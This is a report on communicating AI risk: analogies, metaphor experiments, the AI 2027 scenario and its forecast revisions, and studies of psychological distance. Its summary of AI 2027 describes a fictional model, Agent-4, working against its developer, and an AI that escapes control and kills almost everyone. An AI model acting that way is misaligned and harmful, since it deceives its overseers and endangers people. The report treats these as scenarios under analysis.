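In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the danger of human extinction by AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. It is the best-known sentence to mention AI, pandemics and nuclear war together, but it isn't an analogy.

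The statement ranks priorities, but it gives no probability or date and doesn't explain how AI would cause extinction. One signatory may have thought there was a 1% chance that terrorists would use AI to design a virus, and another may have thought there was a 30% chance that people would lose control of AI itself. Leaving out the details made it easier for people with different views to sign. A reporter who turns the statement into "experts say AI is as dangerous as nuclear war" adds a claim that the signatories didn't make.

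*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), quotes the statement and warns against equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. All-or-nothing thinking of that kind drove some of the most dangerous moments of the arms race. The objection is good against the reporter's version, but weaker against a sentence that only gives the two similar priority.

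Comparing AI to nuclear war can also mislead readers about the kind of uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developer's or user's intent) to the risk from an asteroid. In early 2025, astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. The asteroid was either on course or it wasn't, and more measurements settled the matter. The chance of nuclear war depends on decisions that nobody has made yet, so more observation won't settle it. If AI is like the asteroid, research into whether the danger is real becomes more valuable. But part of the uncertainty about AI also depends on future choices, because people are still designing the systems.

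### Whether metaphors change what people want done

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review by Matthijs Maas, examines how such comparisons affect policy. Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for, or what effects it has. He argues that metaphors can influence a technology at five stages: its invention, research on its effects, the setting of the political agenda, the drafting of policy, and laws and court rulings. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* gives the example of calling AI a "critical strategic asset" or a "generally enabling technology". Maas considers neither term strictly right or wrong, but an official who sees AI as a strategic asset will probably think first about keeping it from rivals.

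In the best-known experiments on this, from 2011, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a report on rising crime in an invented city. They described crime as a beast preying on the city in some versions and as a virus infecting the city in others, but kept the statistics the same. Readers of the "beast" version were more likely than readers of the "virus" version to want stronger policing and punishment, and less likely to want social reform. Few readers thought the metaphor had influenced them.

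Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers repeated the test in four experiments in 2014, adding a version with no metaphor, and found no effect of the metaphors. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that opinions about crime had changed since their first studies, making the original list of answers a poor measure. They updated the measure and found the effect again. Their explanation is reasonable, but communicators shouldn't count on an effect that depends on the answer options. Papers on AI still often cite the original result as if it were settled.

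Making Science Public (2025), a blog about science and language, counts dozens of new papers on AI metaphors in 2025. Most of the debate is about which metaphors people use or should use, and few experiments have tested their effects. The closest recent experiment, in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions of it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the concern that such wording leads people to draw conclusions about a system's mind from what it does.

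Hou and colleagues had 718 Americans answer questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Half the versions used human-like language, such as how models "think", and the others described the same facts in terms of mechanisms. They compared 13 outcomes, including who is to blame for harm and whether AI will replace doctors. When they pooled the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured little or no difference on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. They also cite two earlier experiments, from 2024 and 2025, in which human-like or trust-related wording made no overall difference to people's judgments of AI products.

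Another 97 people read openly alarming articles, one of which warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence in safety testing. This doesn't show that the nuclear analogy changed their views, because the articles also described many dangers directly, and nobody read the same articles without the analogy. This comparison also had no separate control group, only the same people's answers before and after reading.

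Information about real or alleged harm can affect policy views without any metaphor. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), Americans who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections became more likely to support a complete stop to AI development and use. Among those who hadn't read about deception, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats already supported a stop.

Metaphors may matter more when people are about to use a product. Gupta and colleagues report a 2020 experiment by Khadpe and others that gave people different metaphors for a chatbot before they tried it. The more competent the metaphor made the chatbot sound, the less people wanted to adopt or cooperate with it. But deciding whether to use a chatbot is very different from judging a forecast, so this result may not apply to forecasts.

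The evidence on AI analogies is therefore limited. None of these experiments gave one group the nuclear analogy and another the electricity analogy, then asked both what they thought would happen or what governments should do. Until one does, writers have little reason to choose an analogy for its persuasiveness, and a better basis is whether the relations it describes also hold for AI.

### The metaphors people already use

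Readers already have their own analogies for AI. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. They recruited 12,933 people online between May 2023 and August 2024, about 1,000 in each of 12 months, and matched them to the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and education. They removed some answers, including those that appeared to be written by ChatGPT, and sorted most of the remaining 11,790 metaphors into 20 groups.

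The most common comparisons were to a tool and a brain, with about 10% each, followed by a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Only 57 people, or 0.5%, called AI a thief. No group of answers compared AI to nuclear weapons, pandemics or electricity. This is partly because the question was about how AI works, not what it will do to the world, but it suggests that a reader given one of those analogies may first have to stop picturing AI as a helpful assistant.

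The metaphors changed quickly. Over the period, the share that described AI as human-like rose by 34%. Scores for how warm the metaphors made AI sound rose by 41%, while scores for competence fell by 8%. More people compared AI with a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and fewer with a computer or a search engine. The researchers used language models to score the wording of the answers for human-likeness, warmth and competence, so these changes may not fully match what people felt.

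People who gave warm or competent metaphors tended to trust AI more and to be more willing to use it. "God" and "brain" were associated with higher trust, and "thief" with lower trust. People's background and how often they used AI explained 12% of the differences in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. For willingness to adopt AI, the figure rose from 10% to 18%. Cheng and colleagues caution that these results can't show whether the metaphors influence people's attitudes or result from them. Someone who calls AI a thief may do so because she already distrusts it.

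### Testing the conclusion against a rival

A writer can check an analogy in four steps: name the relation that AI and the earlier case share, name the largest difference between them, try a rival analogy, and see whether the conclusion still holds. Suppose a civil servant drafts this sentence: "AI may be able to do day-long software tasks by 2030, but it will take decades to change the economy, as electricity did."

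The analogy between electricity and AI is that firms gain little from either technology until they reorganise around it. The most important difference here is that factory owners had to rebuild their premises for electricity, while most offices can use AI on computers they already have. This could shorten the delay considerably, so the history of electricity is not enough to support a forecast of "decades".

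A computer worm, a program that copies itself across a network, is a good alternative to the comparison with electricity. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that early worms caused billions of dollars of damage and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. No business had to reorganise before this could happen. The conclusion that adoption may take years therefore still holds for employers hoping to become more productive, but not for criminals. The civil servant could write instead: "Even if AI can do day-long software tasks by 2030, many firms may need years to reorganise around it, as factories did with electricity. But criminals could start using it at once."

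People are more likely to skip trying a rival analogy than any other step, because the first analogy already feels like an explanation. The Rockefeller Foundation describes the Johnson administration's 1965 debate about Vietnam as largely a dispute over which earlier crisis Vietnam resembled. Officials who compare AI only with nuclear weapons may spend years designing an inspection agency without first asking what its inspectors would count.

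Several analogies can support the same conclusion. The pandemic comparison supports early warning systems and stronger defences in hospitals, and Kapoor and Narayanan recommend similar policies while expecting AI to spread at the pace electricity did. A government can therefore start on these measures before it knows which analogy is right about speed. They may not be enough against an AI system that people can't control, and we can learn little about that danger from electricity or Covid.

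## Presenting a forecast as a dated scenario

An analogy shows readers how earlier events turned out, while a scenario gives them invented events with dates so they can see how one development might lead to the next. The best-known scenario about AI is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. Kokotajlo used to work on governance at OpenAI. He left because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He now runs the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that produced the scenario.

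### What happens in the story, and how the authors built it

The story begins in mid-2025 with impressive but unreliable AI assistants. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI's help. China pools its research and, in early 2027, steals OpenBrain's leading model. Each generation of AI then helps build the next. In October 2027 somebody leaks a memo to the New York Times with evidence that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to slow down.

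The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, which the authors think more likely, OpenBrain carries on. By the end of 2027 its AI is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to safer methods and people stay in control, partly through luck.

The authors wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 readers. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Lifland told Filan in *50* (2026), an AI safety podcast episode, that the computing power forecasts came early and went straight into the story. The forecasts of when AI would reach each milestone came later, when moving the story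 by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting.

### Why they chose a story

Lifland gave Filan his reasons for writing a scenario. People who talked about an AI takeover rarely worked out what one would look like. He said a specific story gives critics something to disagree with, and general readers are more likely to finish it and feel that the danger is real. The foreword to *AI 2027* adds that claims about the future are often vague, and that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right.

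About a million people visited the story's website in the first few weeks, according to Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo. Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, questioned Kokotajlo at length for the New York Times, under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". JD Vance, the US vice-president, later told Douthat that he had read the paper. A table of probabilities would probably not have reached such a wide audience. But we know much more about how many people read the story than about what they concluded from it. Some took it mainly as a warning about competition with China, although the authors had written that neither ending was a recommendation.

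Lifland was disappointed that so few people wrote good alternative scenarios, even though the authors had offered prizes for them. The authors meant the story to start a debate about many possible futures, but most of the discussion was about one date.

### The year in the title

When the group began its first draft in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027. By publication it was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, acknowledged that Kokotajlo's median had moved. The group kept 2027 as the scenario's date because it was still about the most likely single year and changing it would have been a nuisance.

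In a footnote on the front page of AI 2027, quoted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the authors said their median forecasts were "somewhat longer" than the dates in the story. In November 2025 they added a clearer note to the foreword: "2027 was our modal (most likely) year at the time of publication".

Critics thought this was not enough. titotal (2025) objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the authors presented the story as the product of rigorous modelling, though it didn't match any author's median forecast. The authors accepted some of the technical criticisms and admitted that a graph they had posted on Twitter didn't show a typical result of their model.

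Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, criticized the title in the discussion under his post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). He thought it gave up credibility in 2027 for short-term attention and involved "pretending to be a prophet". Kokotajlo replied that the group would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had complained before the launch, and that with hindsight he preferred "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Another reader called it disingenuous to use the most likely year. A co-author answered that any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles is fine if the writer is open about the choice.

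That is a reasonable rule for a story, but a title reaches many people who never see the footnote. Even in early 2026, when Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI was 2028, he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by the end of 2028. The authors disclosed their medians, but they chose a title that would predictably mislead people about those medians.

### How newspapers reported the revisions

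The group's median dates for AGI, which it defines as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, changed as follows:

| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Around the turn of the year, several newspapers covered the later dates. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists three kinds of error in this coverage. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Some compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in a new one. Others attributed the dates on the group's website to Kokotajlo,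 when the site was using Lifland's estimates.

The second error exaggerates the delay. Comparing a most likely year of 2027 with a median of December 2030 gives a delay of nearly four years, but Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, and his most likely year by only one or two. Inc's headline, which began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", also gets the event wrong. The extinction in the story happens in 2030, and in only one of the endings.

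The group concedes that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently, so the journalists weren't entirely to blame. According to a comment under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group wrote to each publication's contact address. One replied, denying that its article contained any errors.

The dates soon moved earlier. In its April 2026 update, the group gave medians for an Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human programmers. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, compared with about 2029 and 2032 a few months before. A reader who remembered only the headlines about a delay would have missed this change. These dates don't belong in the table above because an Automated Coder is an earlier milestone than AGI.

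In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved the dates slightly earlier again and estimated that events were moving 70 to 90% as fast as in the story. By its calculations, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the story's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. Those dates imply that a pace of 70 to 90% would put its arrival between about February and September 2027.

Kokotajlo was struck that three other methods, based on time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and company revenue, gave nearly identical answers. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks because he chose the inputs to all three, and the group admits that its existing views may have influenced such choices. Brendan Halstead, the update's third forecaster, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

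The August forecasts are also conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The group had been unclear about this before, and only some of its members had been assuming it. Since the group revises its forecasts every few months, a writer should check the current dates and their conditions before quoting a forecast.

### Why details persuade and make a story less likely

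Every detail that a writer adds to a story can only lower the chance that the whole story comes true. If A and B are two events, then

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \le P(A)$$

Suppose there is a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. If that happens, there is a 60% chance that its developers refuse to slow down. If they refuse, there is a 50% chance that the AI has goals that conflict with people's, and if it does, a 50% chance that it kills almost everyone. The chance of the first two events together is then 12%, of the first three 6%, and of all four 3%. The first number is close to the estimate Lifland gave for Kokotajlo, and the other three conditional probabilities are invented. But Lifland told Filan that the AI's particular goals in the story had perhaps a 10 or 20% chance, and that he thought a misaligned AI was less than 50% likely to kill everyone.

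Readers often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a less detailed version of it, although adding details can't make it more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda, and 85% of the students they asked thought she was more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. They called this the conjunction fallacy. Critics have argued that some people read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist". The error becomes much less common when people are asked how many women out of 100 fit each description.

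Another of their experiments is closer to AI forecasting and avoids that objection. In 1982, they asked 115 professional forecasters at a conference about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the less likely event seem more than three times as likely.

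Imagining an event can have a similar effect. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, and they then thought that candidate was more likely to win. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1985) found that the effect depends on how easy the event is to imagine. They told students about an invented disease. Students who imagined having familiar symptoms, such as muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who struggled to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to.

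Alexander's rewrite of the drafts may therefore have made the events seem more probable without adding any evidence for them. None of these experiments used a long story about technology, so we can't estimate from them how large the effect was. They are still a reason to state the probability beside the story, because readers are unlikely to infer it from the number of details.

Any detailed account of the future is improbable as a whole, so it would be unfair to dismiss a scenario for that reason alone. The broader claim can be much more likely than the scenario. In the example above, the chance that AI ever kills almost everyone would be more than 3%, because it could also happen later or by another route.

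Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't fix the problem either. Lifland told Filan that if something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely story for any month leaves it out. But the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, so a story with no surprises is more likely to be wrong than right. Lifland suspects the scenario should have included more of them.

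### Several scenarios with probabilities

*AI 2027* has a second ending, partly so that readers wouldn't overestimate the confidence behind the forecast. But both endings follow the same events up to October 2027, so they show uncertainty about whether people keep control but not about when powerful AI arrives, which is what most of the debate has been about. The text does include a boxed warning that the leap from a competent research engineer to an AI better than everyone at everything, which takes about a year in the story, could plausibly be five times slower or faster. Readers would have been less likely to overlook this uncertainty if a second story had shown the leap taking five years.

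The alternative is to describe several futures and give each a probability. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a study by Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute and others, did this for the US economy. Economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public judged how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were up to 2030, and made forecasts for each case. Under rapid progress, the economists expected the economy to grow roughly 4% a year and the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62% to about 55% by 2050. Those changes would be large, but far smaller than the ones that produce the robot economy in the AI Futures Project's story. The economists disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would exist.

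With this format, readers can see which part of a forecast they disagree with. Suppose an economist gives slow progress a 30% chance, moderate 50% and rapid 20%, and expects yearly growth of 2%, 2.5% and 4% in each case. Her overall forecast is

$$0.3 \times 2\% + 0.5 \times 2.5\% + 0.2 \times 4\% = 2.65\%$$

Someone who doubles the probability of rapid progress from 20% to 40%, taking the extra 20 points from the moderate scenario, gets an average of 2.95%. A treasury official who saw only an average might conclude that AI hardly matters and miss the forecast's one-in-five chance of rapid progress, which would need a different budget.

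Considering several futures may also reduce the bias that comes from imagining only one. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that people who explained how an event could turn out differently became less biased towards the outcome they had explained first. But when Philip Tetlock asked political experts to work through many possible futures for a country, each one began to look likely, and their probabilities added up to well over 100%. The scenarios therefore need to cover every possibility without overlapping, and the writer needs to check that their probabilities add up to 100%. The scenarios should also be equally vivid, since a dramatic "rapid" scenario beside two dull ones will get most of the attention, whatever the percentages are.

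### What a scenario has to include

| What readers need | How the authors of the 2025 story handled it |
|---|---|
| Its probability | Called 2027 the most likely year, with no percentage in the foreword |
| The author's median | In a footnote and supplements; explained in the foreword from November 2025 |
| Its conditions | Unclear about government action until August 2026 |
| Signs that it is failing | Many dated predictions, which they have graded themselves |

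The last row is the scenario's main strength. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo describes the method as writing a detailed path, later checking whether events are following it, and adjusting the speed. The authors consider their section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. They count mid-2026 as more of a miss, because China doesn't seem to have merged its AI projects. They also expected leading American companies to have better security by now.

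Their biggest error was about how important the public thinks AI is. The survey they chose as a measure shows no increase, but they believe AI has become more prominent and wonder whether they should have picked a different survey. They may be right, but forecasters who can replace a measure after seeing an unfavorable result will rarely find that they were wrong. They also dropped some older predictions from the August comparison. It would be better to decide in advance what would count as failure and have someone else grade the predictions.

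A short scenario can include all four items. The story about a small software firm from the start of this report could be rewritten like this:

In a spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed four times in five on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. In one possible scenario, a small software firm leaves an AI to fix its list of bugs overnight in March 2029. By June, the firm has stopped hiring contractors, and in the autumn a bad fix takes its customers offline for two days. Nobody has estimated the chance of these events, but it is much lower than 50%. The scenario assumes that no law or chip shortage holds AI back, and that firms trust it with their code. The March 2029 date is probably too early if the best AI still can't reliably do four-hour tasks at the end of 2027, and it is too late if AI reliably does eight-hour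 tasks before 2029.

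## Whether concrete and near-term messages reduce psychological distance

People who explain AI through job titles, analogies and stories often hope to make it feel less remote. Psychologists call this remoteness psychological distance, meaning how far away something feels in time, place, social relation or likelihood. The argument for reducing it is that concrete messages make AI feel nearer, so people worry more and change what they do. By this argument, someone who reads about a small firm that stops hiring contractors would see that AI could soon affect people like her, worry about it, and perhaps back a retraining scheme.

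Effects usually shrink along such a chain. Researchers often measure them in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. Suppose a message makes AI feel nearer by half a standard deviation, which would be a lot for a short text. If each standard deviation of nearness adds 0.3 to concern, and each standard deviation of concern adds 0.2 to action, the effect on action is

$$0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.03$$

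These numbers are invented, but a two-group experiment would need about 35,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Most studies are far smaller, so it's more informative to examine each step than to ask whether a message changed behaviour in the end.

### Construal level theory

Most research on psychological distance draws on construal level theory, which Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman began developing in the 1990s. According to the theory, people think about distant things abstractly and near things concretely. For example, someone might think of a conference next year as a chance to learn something, but the day before it they might think about which train to catch. The theory applies to spatial, social and hypothetical distance as well as distance in time, so people should also think more abstractly about events in other cities, about strangers, and about things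 that probably won't happen.

Researchers often measure abstraction with a questionnaire that offers two descriptions of each of several everyday actions. "Locking a door", for example, can be described as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". The more often someone chooses the purpose over the steps, the more abstractly they are thinking.

The theory supports the communicators' reasoning less than they tend to assume. It predicts that distance makes people think abstractly, whereas communicators rely on concrete wording to make AI feel near. It describes how people think about something, not how much they worry about it. It also holds that near events draw attention to practical obstacles, while distant ones draw attention to goals and values. A voter who feels that job losses are close might therefore think more about what a retraining scheme costs and less about why it's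 worth having.

### The replication in 78 laboratories

The original experiments were small, and later attempts to repeat them had mixed results. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Each person took part in an experiment on one of the four distances. In the time experiment, half the participants imagined doing everyday activities tomorrow and the other half imagined doing them next year.

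The table gives the effects in standard deviations. A positive number in the middle columns means that distance made people think more abstractly, as the theory predicts.

| Distance | Original study | Replication (95% confidence interval) | How much farther the distant version felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) | 0.98 |
| Place | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 1.22 |
| Social relation | New experiment | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) | 1.58 |
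| Likelihood | New experiment | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | 1.98 |

With an effect of 0.92, someone thinking about next year would give more abstract answers than someone thinking about tomorrow about 74% of the time. With an effect of 0.08, this would happen 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The result for social relation was the opposite of what was predicted because the abstract descriptions also sounded nicer, and people preferred those for someone close to them. When Calderon and colleagues corrected for this, the effect disappeared.

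*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the replication that defends the theory, argues that many participants weren't paying attention or weren't native speakers, that some translations changed the meaning, and that some of the wording meant to create distance was weak or confusing. It also presents a new study and a reanalysis of some of the data, both of which show an effect of time.

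Inattention probably isn't the main reason the estimate was so small. About 17% of participants failed a comprehension check, but excluding them from the experiment on temporal distance gave the same estimate of 0.08. The results also varied no more between laboratories than chance would produce, which would be unlikely if the better-run studies had found a large effect. However, all four experiments used the same questionnaire, which covers only part of the theory's concept of abstraction. Temporal distance may well have an effect, but it is likely to be much smaller than the original study suggested.

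The last column of the table matters more for AI. People felt that next year was clearly farther away than tomorrow, so a few words can change how distant something feels. But many people doubt that AI will take their jobs soon, whereas the order of tomorrow and next year is not in dispute.

### Giving people an earlier date

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether an earlier date makes people more worried about AI. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises their experiment on 2,440 US adults, published in The Journal of Politics. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) dates the survey to March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in jobs from software engineer to nurse. Each of these groups saw a different date for this "transformative AI", either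 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group got no date.

Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and said whether they supported policies such as a universal basic income, job retraining and limits on automation. Shorter timelines generally didn't increase worry or support for these policies. Menon and Zhang also combined the three groups that had read a forecast and found that they were more concerned about technological unemployment than the fourth group but wanted the same policies.

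Accounts differ on how the forecasts affected worry. The university's news article reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but later says that worry rose significantly only in the 2060 group. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the 2060 forecast caused more worry about job loss in the next decade than the 2026 forecast did. The paper's abstract does not support the claim that earlier dates made people more anxious.

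The 2060 group's significant result also does not show that a later date is more frightening. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and worry had to rise by about 0.11 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Suppose the 2060 forecast raised worry by 0.12 and the 2026 forecast by 0.10. Only the 2060 result would be significant, although the effects were almost the same. Combining the three groups lowers the threshold to about 0.09, which makes a small effect easier to detect than in any one group.

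The experiment's clearest evidence is on whether forecasts made AI feel nearer, and they seem not to have. People who read a forecast expected automation only slightly sooner, if at all. Someone who was told "2026" but still believed "2050" didn't feel that AI was near, so her lack of worry is weak evidence on whether nearness causes worry.

### Is an early date too hard to believe?

Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 seemed more credible than 2026. They didn't test this, but a Swedish survey makes it plausible. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked 1,026 Swedes in 2024 whether AI would lead to machines that could do every type of job as well as people. Only 28.4% thought so, and they generally expected it to take more than 20 years. If Americans had similar views, 2026, then about two years away, would have conflicted sharply with their expectations,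 while 2060 would have fitted them fairly well.

These beliefs may not be very firm. More of the Swedes expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than expected machines that could do every job. People who haven't thought much about a question might be easy to persuade, but they could also dismiss any surprising date as hype.

The credibility explanation has a problem if ScienceBlog describes the question correctly. Someone who believes that AI will take jobs in 2060 has little reason to worry about losing their own by 2034. The forecast might have convinced people that change would start gradually and reach them earlier, or the result might be chance. Researchers could test the credibility explanation by giving everyone the same date but different evidence for it. One group might read that "experts predict" job losses by 2030, while another reads who the experts are,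 how many answered and what probability they gave. Both groups would then say how likely they think the forecast is.

People who rejected the 2026 date weren't necessarily being stubborn, since the Forecasting Research Institute's experts also think general AI is probably decades away.

The fieldwork also dates from March 2024, when AI couldn't yet do software tasks that take a person several hours and few people had seen an AI agent at work. By June 2026, according to Maxwell School's *Zhang Quoted in Christian Science Monitor Article on Americans’ Skepticism of AI* (2026), Americans were significantly more sceptical about AI than people in most other countries, and job loss was among their concerns. People might find an early date easier to believe now, and a repeat of the experiment could well find more worry.

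A repeat seems less likely to change the policy result, because two sets of experiments about five years apart had the same outcome. The Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) reports the earlier set, three experiments by Zhang in which making people more aware of workplace automation didn't increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it.

An average effect of zero can hide large changes. In a survey experiment on automation, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg found that people's responses depended on their existing beliefs about the future of work, and that the effects on their policy preferences went in opposite directions. If half the readers become six percentage points more likely to support retraining and the other half become six points less likely, the average doesn't change. A communicator who knows the audience may therefore have a larger effect than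 the average suggests, but possibly in the opposite direction from the one she wants.

### Concern about extinction and about present harms

Some people worry that vivid warnings about the distant future distract the public from harm that AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, and published the results in PNAS in April 2025. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about AI's benefits.

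The headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of one, but no less concerned about present harms. Participants remained much more worried about biased decisions and job losses than about extinction. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers.

But governments have fixed budgets. A ministry that can afford only one new team has to choose between testing for catastrophic abilities and investigating biased hiring software, even if voters care about both. Freire and colleagues point out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. They also cite Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible.

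People may worry more about present harms than about extinction because biased decisions and job losses are better documented and easier to understand, rather than because they are nearer. Construal level theory also counts likelihood as a kind of distance, so anything that seems more probable is "nearer" by definition, and it isn't surprising that people worry more about probable dangers. To show that nearness itself matters, an experiment would have to change how soon or how close the harm is without changing how likely people think it is.

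Social closeness can also make a danger seem smaller. In spring 2021, Williams, Rauwolf and colleagues (*Closing the Gap*, 2024) asked people to rate the risk of catching Covid in various situations. People rated high-risk situations 5.6 out of 7 with friends or family and 6.0 with strangers, although the situations were otherwise equally risky. They were also more willing to take the risk with people they knew. In a later part of the study, concrete information about how the virus spreads made people less willing to take risks.

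The study was small, with about 150 people recruited mainly through social media. It compared the same people before and after they received the information, and it measured what they said they would do. Still, concrete information about the danger made people more careful, while closeness to the people involved made them less careful, and communicators often treat the two as one. Calling AI an "assistant" or a "colleague" could also make people less careful, since it makes AI familiar without explaining how anything might go wrong. Using a helpful chatbot every day might have the same effect.

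### Which warnings people find compelling

Campaigners have started to apply the idea that nearer risks motivate people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate the danger to their own lives. They propose talking about jobs and children instead.

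A survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four random messages each time. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

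This method ranks messages well because people have to choose between them and can't rate them all highly. But it measures only relative strength, so the ranking could be the same if all 18 messages were twice as persuasive or if none persuaded anybody. The study had no control group that saw no message, and it didn't give participants a chance to sign a petition or contact a representative. The paper's conclusion that jobs and children have the greatest potential to "mobilize people" therefore goes further than the test, which measured what people found compelling.

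The themes also differ in much more than nearness. Parents care about children, and an argument about jobs is easier to follow than one about losing control of AI. The wording of a single message could also matter a great deal. One of the three mental health messages, a short story about an AI therapist, did badly enough to pull down the theme's average. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, so they have a professional interest in finding messages that mobilise people. They would presumably want to know if a message didn't work, but an independent test would be more convincing.

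People can rank an issue low and still be concerned about it. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In their own survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. The two figures come from different questions, but they give little reason to think that a risk's nearness greatly affects how many people are concerned about it.

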